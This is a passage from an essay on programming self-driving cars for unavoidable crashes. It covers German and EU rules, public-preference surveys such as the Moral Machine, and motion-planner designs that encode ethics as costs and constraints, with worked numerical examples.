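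The last step is the weak point, because two citizens can share the commitments "reduce harm" and "do not endanger people who were safe" and still weigh them differently. In the invented collision, one would find a system plausible that sends the car onto the pavement, while the other would want it to brake in its lane. Brändle and Schmidt acknowledge this possibility and call for empirical research. Researchers can measure how citizens' weights differ, but their findings can't settle whose weights a regulator should use.

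### How much citizens share

The rules regulators can set therefore depend on how much citizens agree. Brändle and Schmidt call an overlapping consensus substantial if citizens share many principles and background beliefs, such as a duty not to treat people as objects or the view that killing differs from letting die. Regulators could then write precise rules on the risks a car may impose on its passengers and on others. Brändle and Schmidt give the example of a rule that a car must keep its direction if it cannot significantly reduce the risk to the least advantaged party.

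In the invented collision, braking in lane leaves the pedestrian with a risk of 0.45. If the car swerves onto the pavement, the person worst off is the bystander, at 0.18. If it swerves into the oncoming car, nobody faces a risk above 0.10. Either swerve significantly reduces the highest risk anyone faces, so the example rule does not keep the car in its lane. A car that then minimised the worst individual risk would steer into the oncoming car. Agreement on principles can therefore support this action, which agreement on verdicts would exclude because strict consequentialism and the two deontological rules all forbade it.

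If the consensus is insubstantial, meaning that citizens share only a few vague principles, regulators could hold the cars to roughly the same law as human drivers as a stopgap. The engineer Chris Gerdes similarly appeals to the duties drivers already have. Brändle and Schmidt find this stopgap unsatisfying because traffic law relies on terms such as "anticipatory driving" that are hard to turn into code, and because a machine could follow better rules than a human can.

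Citizens might also refuse to allow the cars at all. They might disagree about how good a driver the car has to match, or they might be unsure whether automated driving is permissible and prefer caution. Even with a substantial consensus, they would have to forbid the cars if they shared an absolute duty not to treat anyone as an object and thought that every automated decision about risk violates it. A ban could also follow if engineers relied on machine learning and couldn't ensure that the software had learned the agreed values.

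### The German rules of 2017

Germany made the first official attempt at shared rules. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had fourteen members under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. They included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national automobile club and the consumer federation. If all the members of such a group accept a rule, that is fair evidence that people with different moral doctrines can agree on it, though the group can't speak for all citizens.

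Four of its twenty rules matter most for collisions. Rule 5 says that designers should prevent dilemmas from arising, for example through defensive driving and better brakes. Rule 7 gives human life top priority, so a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. Rule 8 holds that nobody can program a true choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Rule 9 has four parts:

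- Any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, is strictly forbidden.
- Offsetting victims against one another is also forbidden.
- General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The explanatory text shows why the second and third parts of Rule 9 are in tension. The Ethics Commission defends programming that minimises the number of victims, if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest. In line with a 2006 Constitutional Court ruling on hijacked aircraft, it refuses to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It also suggests that if several people are already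 in imminent danger, the car should perhaps take the course that kills the fewest. The members reached no consensus on that point and asked for further study.

The comparison with vaccination depends heavily on the words "every road user equally". Suppose someone is the pedestrian in a share *p* of the hypothetical collisions and the bystander in the rest. Their average risk is 0.45*p* if cars always brake and 0.18(1 − *p*) if cars always swerve onto the pavement, so swerving is better for them if *p* is greater than 2/7. Most people might gain from a policy of swerving, but people with different habits would gain different amounts, and a person who seldom crosses roads would lose. A deontologist who accepts the vaccination argument therefore has good grounds to reject this application of it.

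Under the last part of Rule 9, the car should probably not swerve onto the pavement, since the bystander has nothing to do with the danger. But it is unclear whether a 30 per cent chance of hitting someone counts as sacrificing them. This part of the rule does not rule out swerving left, because the oncoming driver takes part in creating mobility risks.

Braking injures 0.9 people on average, while swerving left injures one, because it has a 50% chance of causing a collision that would hurt two people. Braking is therefore slightly better if the car minimises the number of injuries, but swerving left is much better if it minimises their severity. The interviewee in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* favours counting severity, and thinks a car should not kill one person when it could merely graze several. The interviewee expects manufacturers to make different choices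 in the thousands of cases in between.

### What became law

Germany's parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, translates the relevant clause, section 1e(2) no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
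- takes the importance of different legal interests into account if harm to one of them is unavoidable, with human life having the highest priority;
- does not weigh people by personal characteristics if harm to human life is unavoidable.

Hölzer (2025) listed the same three requirements in *Enter Technico* in December. The clause omits the ban on offsetting victims and the protection for uninvolved people. Its wording would therefore allow a car to swerve onto the pavement in the invented collision, because doing so carries the lowest total risk and does not depend on personal characteristics. The constitution may still forbid this, because most German legal scholars read the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law as a strict ban on offsetting lives.

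A German decree of 2022 added what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative said that the company's cars would put their occupants first. Under this rule, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives must not give those people lower priority than its occupants.

European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains a similar rule and also forbids weighing people by personal characteristics. The car must minimise risks to its occupants and other road users, and its strategy should take the vulnerability of road users into account. Like the German statute, the regulation has no rule on choosing between a larger and a smaller group. Kirchmair found no federal or state law on such dilemmas in the United States as of 2023.

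The table compares what the two families of theory can make of the German and European provisions.

| Provision | Consequentialism | Deontology | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before property and animals | Accepts in most cases | Accepts | Property damage that later injures people, such as an oil spill |
| No weighing by personal features | Accepts as a general rule, though a maximiser may want to save the young | Accepts | Whether a helmet is a personal feature |
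| No offsetting of victims | Rejects, unless the ban has better results overall | Accepts | How to combine it with reducing injuries |
| General programming to reduce injuries | Accepts | Accepts if everyone's risk falls | Whether to count injuries or their severity |
| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | Accepts only if the rule has better results overall | Accepts | Who is uninvolved, and how much risk is a sacrifice |
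| Outsiders not ranked below occupants | Accepts | Accepts | Whether outsiders may come first |

Lawmakers enacted mainly the provisions that both sides can accept and left out the two that divide them most, roughly as one would expect of legislation based on an overlapping consensus. This leaves manufacturers to decide how to program the car for the remaining cases.

Kirchmair objects to this, arguing that states' duty to protect life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights neither forbids nor requires programming that saves the larger group, but may support it. On this argument, all road users face similar dangers, and if they did not know which group they would be in, they would have reason to prefer cars that protect the larger one. The argument resembles the comparison with vaccination and has the same weakness, since people's exposure to danger on the road varies.

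### The European recommendations of 2020

An expert group appointed by the European Commission took a different approach in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), which makes twenty recommendations, two of them about the distribution of risk. The report defines a dilemma as a situation in which the car will inevitably harm at least one person or group and its behaviour determines whom. Under Recommendation 6, which lists no forbidden choices, the car's behaviour in a dilemma may simply emerge from the way it distributes risk all the time, as long as that distribution follows the principles in Recommendation 5.

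Recommendation 5 is meant to correct inequalities between categories of road users. Researchers would compare the harm each category suffers with the time it spends on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5 per cent of the hours but 15 per cent of the deaths, regulators could require cars to slow down near them and give them more room, provided that the cars could detect cyclists reliably and the total harm to any other category did not rise above its present level. Bonnefon and colleagues insist that this does not value cyclists' lives more highly, since it only corrects an existing disadvantage.

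Both theories can support this recommendation for everyday driving. The extra caution reduces harm where it is greatest, and it places the burden on the people who bring heavy vehicles onto the road. Engineers have since built a motion planner around the European report. But a statistical principle gives little guidance on a single collision. Swerving into the oncoming car would move risk from a pedestrian to people in cars, which fits the recommendation's aim. Swerving onto the pavement would only move it from one pedestrian to another, and statistics on categories of road users cannot show whether that is acceptable.

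Bonnefon and colleagues leave such questions open. They say it may be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. They ask researchers, manufacturers and policymakers to involve the public in working out what Recommendation 6 implies, which makes it important to know what the public thinks.

### What the public prefers

The largest study is the Moral Machine experiment, an online platform on which 2.3 million people made about 40 million decisions. Each participant saw 13 dilemmas in which a car had to kill one of two individuals or groups, and the researchers then estimated how much each characteristic affected the choice (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, 2024). Participants spared larger groups 51 percentage points more often than smaller ones, and the young 49 points more often than the old. The difference was 35 points in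 favor of people of high social status and 12 points in favor of women.

These results seem to clash with the German rules twice, since participants offset victims and also distinguished between people by age, status and gender. But they had no way of saying that a characteristic should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, therefore offered some of their 2,352 British and American participants a third answer, that the car should treat both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 97.9 per cent took it. One flaw was that the third answer did not mention killing, which made it sound more pleasant than the other two. In a second study, with 843 Americans, they reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Paulo and colleagues give these percentages:

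| Preference | Two options only | Equality offered, first wording | Equality offered, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| Save the young | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |

Most people therefore agree with the codes on age when the question gives them that option, but a majority wanted to save more people under either wording.

Hölzer disputes the 81.6 per cent figure, saying the study's supplement shows that 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment and only 17.9 per cent preferred to save more people. Hölzer is probably mistaken. Bigman and Gray report that the only substantial change from their first study concerned people who break the law, but on Hölzer's reading, support for equal treatment regardless of numbers would have jumped from 39.7 to 81.6 per cent. The Moral Machine researchers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, compared the two supplementary tables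 in their reply to Bigman and Gray and found that the new wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A fall from 39.7 to 17.9 per cent fits that range.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 participants who, after their 13 decisions, could adjust sliders showing the preferences the researchers had inferred. Putting a slider in the middle meant treating both sides equally. Participants still strongly preferred saving more people and saving the young, but their preference for saving people of high status gave way to equality. Paulo and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't want to contradict their earlier choices. They also point out that "equality" could mean either ignoring personal characteristics or choosing at random. A car that chose at random would hit the larger group about half the time.

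Public opinion may clash with another part of the German report, in which the Ethics Commission wrote that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others. In six online studies reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, Jean-François Bonnefon and two colleagues found in 2016 that participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people. But the researchers warned that a law requiring such cars could delay a safer technology and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

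The survey answers and the German rules do conflict over numbers, but less than they appear to. The survey questions describe deaths that are certain, and the German rules do not rule out general programming that reduces injuries. Bigman and Gray also surveyed only people in Britain and the United States, who have no particular reason to share the German constitution's view of human dignity.

### Whether public preferences should count

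The philosopher John Harris thinks such surveys are worthless for ethics. In a 2020 attack on the Moral Machine, he compared it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that majorities can be wrong, but so can philosophers, whose moral intuitions also shift with the order and wording of examples. They accept that regulators must be able to dismiss a majority that wants to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons. Keeling's point therefore still applies, because regulators then need a standard that does not come from the survey.

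Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, turn to human rights. As Hölzer describes their method, a policy gains support the more it matches both public preferences and established moral theories, and human rights break the tie if the result is unclear. In their example of age, Moral Machine participants favoured the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred equality. Utilitarians would save the young, who have more life ahead of them, while Kantians forbid the distinction. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore apply the right to equality and conclude that cars should ignore age. They see no such tie over the number of people at risk, and would have the car protect the larger group.

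Brändle and Schmidt give surveys a smaller role. They treat the answers as judgments to examine alongside the values already present in law, and they deny that a majority in the Moral Machine could legitimise a political decision. This seems the better use of the evidence, given how much the answers depend on the wording of the question, but it does not give regulators a way to decide between conflicting ethical theories.

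Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg, welcomes the attention to public opinion but doubts that the method is sufficient. Appealing to human rights may add nothing to what a moral theory already implies about discrimination. It can also rule out a policy without showing which of the others is right. Some of the survey questions are unrealistic, because cars cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status and cannot always count the people in front of them.

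Hölzer concludes that a car should brake by default instead of swerving. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already comes close to this. It allows an evasive manoeuvre only if the manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and for others, causes no collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Neither swerve in the invented collision is certain to meet the second condition, so the car would brake.

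Hölzer's reason, similar to Davnall's, is that the results of swerving are hard to predict. A car that leaves the road may roll over, lose grip or hit someone its sensors missed. The argument would be much weaker if the car's risk estimates were reliable, and Hölzer limits it to the period before engineers can manage these uncertainties.

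## Writing ethical rules as constraints and costs in the motion planner

A motion planner can follow rules such as braking by default, putting people before property and limiting the risk to any one person only if they are expressed mathematically. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) write consequentialist aims as terms of the planner's cost function and deontological rules as constraints, which are conditions that a trajectory must meet.

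### Aims as costs

Their first example has no ethical content. A car should follow a desired path and steer smoothly, so the cost function has one term for each aim:

J = C<sub>1</sub> Σ e(i)² + C<sub>2</sub> Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The planner calculates the total cost, J, over N future moments. The error e(i) is the distance between the desired path and the car's predicted position at moment i. The first sum adds the squares of these errors from i = 1 to N, so one large error raises J more than several small ones with the same total length. The second sum adds the size of each change in δ(j), the steering angle at moment j, from j = 1 to N − 1. The designer sets the weights C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>.

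Suppose N is 3. The first trajectory is 0.1 metres from the path at each moment, and its steering changes add up to 10 degrees. The second is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 metres from the path, and its steering changes add up to 1 degree. The squared errors add up to 0.03 for the first and 0.50 for the second. If C<sub>1</sub> is 10 and C<sub>2</sub> is 1, the costs are 10.3 and 6, so the car takes the second trajectory. If C<sub>1</sub> is 100 instead, the costs are 13 and 51, so the car takes the first.

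Engineers can add an ethical aim to the formula as another term, such as the expected damage to all road users. Google did something similar in a 2015 patent that Goodall discusses in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020). In the patent's example, a car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic signal, and the software must decide whether to move into the left lane for a better view. It multiplies each possible harm by its probability. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a harm value of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, which gives 2. Interfering with a planned right turn has a value of only 50 but is certain, which gives 50. The inconvenience weighs 25 times as much as the danger, and whether that is reasonable depends on where the figure of 20,000 came from.

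Gerdes and Thornton doubt that a single cost function can capture all of a car's ethics. A car that minimised damage to society would sometimes sacrifice its owner. A car that put its occupants first would hit a pedestrian rather than another vehicle, because that does less harm to the people inside. The car's information is also poor, since its sensors may not detect a person's posture, let alone whether they are wearing a helmet. Gerdes and Thornton would reserve costs for goals that can be traded off against each other. An automated taxi might put more weight on comfort, and an automated ambulance might leave a wider margin around pedestrians.

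### Rules as constraints

Gerdes and Thornton advise against protecting pedestrians by assigning a collision a cost a million times that of a sharp turn of the wheel. Costs of such different sizes can make the calculation unstable, so that the car's steering or braking changes rapidly or becomes extreme. They also obscure a priority that the designer could state outright: the car should avoid the collision however sharply it has to turn. A hard constraint expresses this priority by removing every trajectory that leads to a collision before the planner compares costs, so no gain in comfort or speed can outweigh a collision.

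Hard constraints fail when no trajectory meets all of them. Suppose the car in the invented collision must not endanger a pedestrian, cross the double line or leave the road. Braking in lane and not braking both endanger the pedestrian, one swerve crosses the line, and the other leaves the road for the pavement. The moral dilemma appears in the mathematics as an infeasible planning problem. Infeasibility becomes more common as a designer adds constraints. A solver would correctly report that no solution exists, but the moving car would still need a trajectory to follow.

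Engineers deal with this by adding slack variables, which turn hard constraints into soft ones. For example, a rule might require the car to stay at least 1.5 metres from a cyclist. If d is the distance between them, the hard constraint is d ≥ 1.5. The soft version is d ≥ 1.5 − s, where the slack variable s is zero or more, and the planner adds a penalty of w × s to the cost. On a road that leaves only 1.2 metres, s is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.3w. The planner can now always find a trajectory, and the penalty favours trajectories that break the rule as little as possible.

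If w is large enough, the car comes closer than 1.5 metres only when it has no alternative. If w is too small, it will also do so for a faster or smoother ride. The designer can rank several soft constraints by giving the more important ones larger penalties.

Gerdes and Thornton describe the result as a hybrid. The car follows deontological rules until it reaches a dilemma, then uses the penalties to resolve it in a consequentialist way.

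### Three rules about collisions

For the rules themselves, they start from Asimov's laws but replace "harm" with "collision", because a car can detect a collision much more easily than it can predict an injury. In order of priority, their rules are:

1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding that would break the first rule.
3. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding that would break one of the first two.

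In the invented collision, braking, not braking and swerving onto the pavement all risk hitting a pedestrian, so all three break the first rule. Swerving into the oncoming car (option B) breaks only the second rule, which has lower priority here, so the car chooses B. If the planner also multiplies each penalty by the probability of the collision, the car still chooses B as long as the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is more than about 1.7 times the penalty for hitting a car.

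B is the manoeuvre that strict consequentialism and the two deontological rules all forbid. Gerdes and Thornton's rules lead to it because they neither add up risks nor prohibit redirecting harm. They protect people who are not enclosed in a vehicle. Many consequentialists and deontologists would accept that principle in general, though strict versions of both theories reject its result here.

The rules need only a rough classification of what is in the car's way, which Gerdes and Thornton thought sensors could already provide in 2016. They admit that the rules will not always produce the best outcome, since a slight injury to a pedestrian may harm society less than serious damage to property, but they think people might accept this in return for cars that clearly put human life first. The rules are harder to defend when they favor a head-on crash with a car carrying five people over a slow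 bump against a cyclist.

Ignoring injury also undervalues braking. If the car were certain to hit the pedestrian even after braking, the rules would rate braking no better than carrying on, although braking reduces the harm from 0.9 to 0.5. A cost for abrupt deceleration could then lead the planner not to brake, which both theories forbid. A designer can prevent this with a penalty for impact speed, but that brings back part of the injury estimate that Gerdes and Thornton wanted to avoid.

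They also ask whether the car should hand control to a person when it predicts a crash, a question that no penalty can settle. Every automated vehicle they knew of had an emergency switch that did this. Such a switch puts human commands above the protection of life, reversing the order in Asimov's laws, and may give control to someone who wasn't watching the road a second earlier.

### Traffic law as a constraint or a cost

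Gerdes and Thornton consider adding a fourth rule, that the car must obey traffic law unless doing so conflicts with the first three. They point out, however, that people do not treat traffic law as absolute. Drivers exceed the speed limit by a few miles per hour and cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked van. Google's early cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to come to a complete halt, which they seldom did.

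The simulations show how the choice affects a car on a two-lane road with a hard shoulder when an obstacle blocks its lane. The planner uses the cost function for path and steering, and the car can stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder.

| Lane boundaries | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints, or a very high cost to cross | Stops behind the obstacle and stays there |
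| Soft, with a low cost on the left where passing is legal | Passes on the left if no traffic is coming |
| Soft, with a high cost on the left where passing is dangerous | Passes on the shoulder if that is safe |

The first car is in the same position as the car in Lin's fallen-branch example, and it also lengthens the obstruction for everyone behind it. In the second and third cases, avoiding collisions remains a firm constraint, and the planner relaxes only the lane boundary. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that a car could treat collisions deontologically and the rules of the road consequentially.

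But all three cars could have stopped without breaking a rule. The second and third cross the line because waiting adds more to the planner's total cost than the penalty for crossing does. This may well be sensible, but it means the planner weighs the lane boundary against other costs rather than treating it as a rule to break only when every alternative also breaks a rule.

The choice also changes the result in the invented collision. If the double line and the kerb are hard constraints, the planner rules out both swerves and the car brakes in its lane. A designer who treats road markings as absolute can therefore reach the deontologist's verdict without considering whether to redirect harm.

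The Law Commission of England and Wales asked the public and industry about similar cases and received 178 responses. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) examined the published ones in *Ethics of automated vehicles*. Some respondents thought that a car should never break the speed limit, because any tolerance would become the new limit in practice and a car should not start a manoeuvre that needs extra speed. Others would allow a car to speed for a few seconds, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives. None wanted cars to go much faster than the limit.

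The second case was mounting the kerb, as the car does in manoeuvre C. British law makes it an offence to drive on a footpath but accepts saving life as a defence. A minority of respondents would never allow an automated car to do this. Most thought that avoiding a collision could justify it as a last resort, if the car took care around pedestrians and cyclists. Some suggested that the car should compare the probability and severity of a collision on the road with those of a collision on the pavement. They would let it leave the road only at fairly low speed and with no hazard in sight, which rules out manoeuvre C because of the bystander.

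Reed and colleagues take this disagreement as evidence that nobody can list the right exceptions in advance. Human drivers manage with vague terms such as "due care", and the police overlook many small offences. But an automated car records its speed continuously, so a prosecutor could find every small breach. Strict obedience can also be dangerous because other drivers may not expect it. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped at junctions.

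Reed and colleagues propose an "ethical goal function", a formula defining good and bad driving behaviour, which the car uses when the traffic rules are not enough. Governments would set it after public consultation, test it in simulation and revise it as evidence came in. Reed and colleagues reject the "ethical knob" that Giuseppe Contissa and two colleagues proposed in 2017, which would let passengers choose an altruistic, impartial or egoistic car. A passenger who chose the egoistic setting could cause the death of a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed.

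Public control of the formula answers the complaint that manufacturers would be making the law. But people would still have to decide what the formula is, and respondents who could not agree on when a car should mount a kerb seem unlikely to agree on a numerical value for doing so.

### A planner that distributes risk

Engineers and an ethicist at the Technical University of Munich have written a more complete formula for the planner they built around the European expert report. European Scientist quotes one of them, Franziska Poszler, as saying that traditional ethical theories had led to "a dead end", because in many traffic situations the car had to violate some principle whatever it did. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) therefore uses degrees of risk.

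Their planner calculates the risk that each sampled trajectory poses to every road user. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and compares costs only among those in the highest non-empty level.

A neural network predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain that prediction is, which gives the probability of a collision. The harm depends first on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. For a collision between A and B, the change for A is

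Δv<sub>A</sub> = m<sub>B</sub> / (m<sub>A</sub> + m<sub>B</sub>) × √(v<sub>A</sub>² + v<sub>B</sub>² − 2v<sub>A</sub>v<sub>B</sub> cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. A car of 1,500 kilograms that hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kilograms at 10 metres per second changes the pedestrian's speed by about 9.5 metres per second and its own by about 0.5. A second formula converts this into a harm score between 0 and 1:

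H = 1 / (1 + e<sup>c₀ − c₁Δv − c<sub>area</sub></sup>)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> are constants, and c<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues measured harm as the probability of serious injury and fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They left out age, gender and property damage, in keeping with the official codes.

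A trajectory lasts several seconds, and the planner takes the highest risk to a cyclist at any moment as that cyclist's risk for the whole trajectory. It does not add up the risks from successive moments because they are not independent.

The levels of validity include a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. A car that would exceed this limit by overtaking a cyclist has to stay behind, however much time it loses. The limit is a soft constraint, because the planner may exceed it when there is no other option. While valid trajectories exist, the cost function adds up risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. When none exist, the planner considers only risk.

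The risk cost combines four principles. In the table, R<sub>i</sub> is the risk to road user i, n is the number of road users and γ is an exponent of at least 1.

| Principle | Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J<sub>B</sub> = Σ R<sub>i</sub> / n | A high average risk |
| Equality | J<sub>E</sub> = Σ \|R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>\| / number of pairs | Differences in risk between people |
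| Worst possible harm | J<sub>M</sub> = (highest H)<sup>γ</sup> | The most severe harm, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | J<sub>R</sub> = Σ r<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub> / n | Nothing: the planner subtracts it |

The full formula is J<sub>Risk</sub> = w<sub>B</sub>J<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>E</sub>J<sub>E</sub> + w<sub>M</sub>J<sub>M</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>J<sub>R</sub>, where each w is a weight. The number r<sub>i</sub> measures how responsible someone is for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule, and ranges from 0 to just under 1. Drivers get a small amount of responsibility whatever they do, because heavy vehicles bring most of the risk into traffic. A person's responsibility reduces how much their own risk counts, but never to zero.

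This formula appears to contain two errors in the preprint. Its last term repeats J<sub>B</sub>, which would cancel the first term, but should be J<sub>R</sub> according to the accompanying text. The responsibility term also lacks a division by n. Without it, if there were four road users, anyone whose responsibility exceeded a quarter would count negatively, and the car could lower its cost by endangering them. Geisslinger and colleagues say they designed the term to prevent this, so they presumably intended the division.

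### The invented collision under the formula

The four people involved in the collision are the pedestrian, the oncoming driver, the passenger and the bystander. With every weight and the exponent set to 1, and without the responsibility term, the costs are as follows.

| Manoeuvre | Average risk | Inequality | Worst harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 0.113 | 0.225 | 0.500 | 0.838 |
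| B. Swerve into the oncoming car | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.317 |
| C. Swerve onto the pavement | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.600 | 0.735 |
| D. Do not brake | 0.225 | 0.450 | 0.900 | 1.575 |

For B, the two people at risk face 0.10 each, so the average over four people is 0.05. Four of the six possible pairs differ by 0.10, so the average difference is 0.067. The worst harm is 0.2.

The car swerves into the oncoming traffic, as it does under Gerdes and Thornton's rules. A maximum acceptable risk would not change this. A limit of 0.15 per person would allow only manoeuvre B, and if a lower limit excluded all four manoeuvres, the planner would fall back on the risk cost, which is lowest for B.

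Manoeuvre B scores best by a wide margin, mainly because of the worst-harm term. That term does not multiply harm by probability, so it tends to be much larger than the other two, and its principle has more influence even when the weights are equal. The imbalance would be greater in ordinary traffic, where collisions are very unlikely. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced the exponent to reduce this imbalance, but no exponent changes the order of the four manoeuvres here.

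Changing the weights has a limited effect on which option the planner chooses. C has a slightly lower average risk than B, but the planner chooses it only if total risk has about 85 times the weight of each of the other two principles. Without the responsibility term, no choice of weights can give a deontologist who wants the car to brake in its lane that result, because A is worse than B on all three principles.

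A more serious flaw is that the equality term can make the planner select a trajectory that puts one person at greater risk and benefits nobody. Suppose that only two people are involved, a cyclist with a risk of 0.2 and a passenger with none. The average risk is 0.1 and the difference is 0.2, which add up to a cost of 0.30. If another trajectory leaves the cyclist's risk unchanged but raises the passenger's to 0.1, the average rises to 0.15 but the difference falls to 0.1, so the cost drops to 0.25. The planner therefore selects the second trajectory, as long as the worst harm is the same in both.

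Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The objection matters here because consequentialists and deontologists can both forbid such a trajectory, for the same reason they forbid D. The formula avoids the problem if the weight on equality is at most half the weight on total risk, which rules out the equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their tests.

### What the simulations found

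Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and hand-built traffic scenes. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Since most risks were close to zero under all three planners, they looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users.

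Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one moved some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to its own car, and lowered their risk by more than it raised the car's. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than other people, because a crash hurts them more.

The accidents in the simulations are less clear evidence that the ethical planner protects vulnerable people. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under it as under the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but they leave the planner's own estimates as most of the evidence for this protection.

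The other road users in the simulations followed fixed courses and did not react to the car. The researchers therefore did not test the responsibility principle, the part of the formula that most resembles a deontologist's concern with who caused the danger. The only uncertainty they accounted for was in predicting where other road users would go. In 2023 their university, TUM, announced plans to test the software on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

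The weights and the maximum acceptable risk were left for society to decide. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) later proposed another decision model and listed value-laden terms that still needed a technical definition.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the planner assesses risk only from the car's perspective. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may detect that it has enough room, while the other driver does not know it is there. They also object that the planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each party. This second objection seems mistaken, since the harm formula depends on mass and treats pedestrians separately, but the point about blind spots still holds.

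Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that also estimates how predictable the car is to others, and tested it in 683 simulated scenarios. Balancing everyone's perspectives, rather than considering only the car's, raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A version that considered only other people's perspectives did worst overall, because it put the car in considerable danger for little extra benefit. In these simulations, too, the traffic did not react, and the researchers set other drivers' uncertainty by hand.

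*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) compares an ethical cost with an ethical constraint, which neither of the other studies does, using a car that learns by trial and error in simulation. It reuses the formulas for harm, total risk, equality and worst harm, again without responsibility. One version of the car subtracted this ethical cost from its reward, and another had to keep the cost below a limit. On 75 unfamiliar scenes recorded in American cities, the average risk to others was 0.398 without the ethical cost, 0.158 with the penalty and 0.071 with the strictest limit.

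This advantage cannot be credited to constraints alone, because the best version also used a training method that repeated rare dangerous moments more often. Without that method, the car with the strictest limit scored 0.165, no better than the car with the penalty. Li and Okhrin also report that ethical cars protected their own occupants better than selfish ones, but this was true only under the two stricter limits. Under the loosest limit, occupants faced a risk of 0.025 in the selfish car and 0.031 in the ethical one.

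### Whether costs decide everything that matters

A deontologist may suspect that all these designs are really consequentialist, because their constraints hold only while the car can easily respect them. In an emergency, the constraints become penalties, and the planner chooses the option with the lowest total penalty. Gerdes and Thornton say this happens in dilemmas. Geisslinger and colleagues' design replaces its limit on risk with a cost function when someone is about to get hurt.

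Li and Okhrin's experiment illustrates how small the difference between a constraint and a cost can be. Their constraint is consequentialist, because it limits the expected total of ethical costs over time and does not forbid any particular act. The training method enforces this limit by giving the ethical cost a weight and adjusting that weight as the car learns.

The suspicion is less convincing about cost functions in general, because a cost doesn't have to measure results. The planner can add a penalty k to total risk whenever the car redirects harm, much as in the weighing of the two theories, and the car again brakes if k is more than 0.27. Under the formula of Geisslinger and colleagues, a penalty slightly over 0.52 also makes the car brake. No choice of their existing weights could do this, so the formula lacked a term for the deontologist's concern.

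Reed and colleagues argue that an ethical goal function can depend on the agent and the action as well as the outcome, and they distinguish it from classical utilitarianism for that reason.

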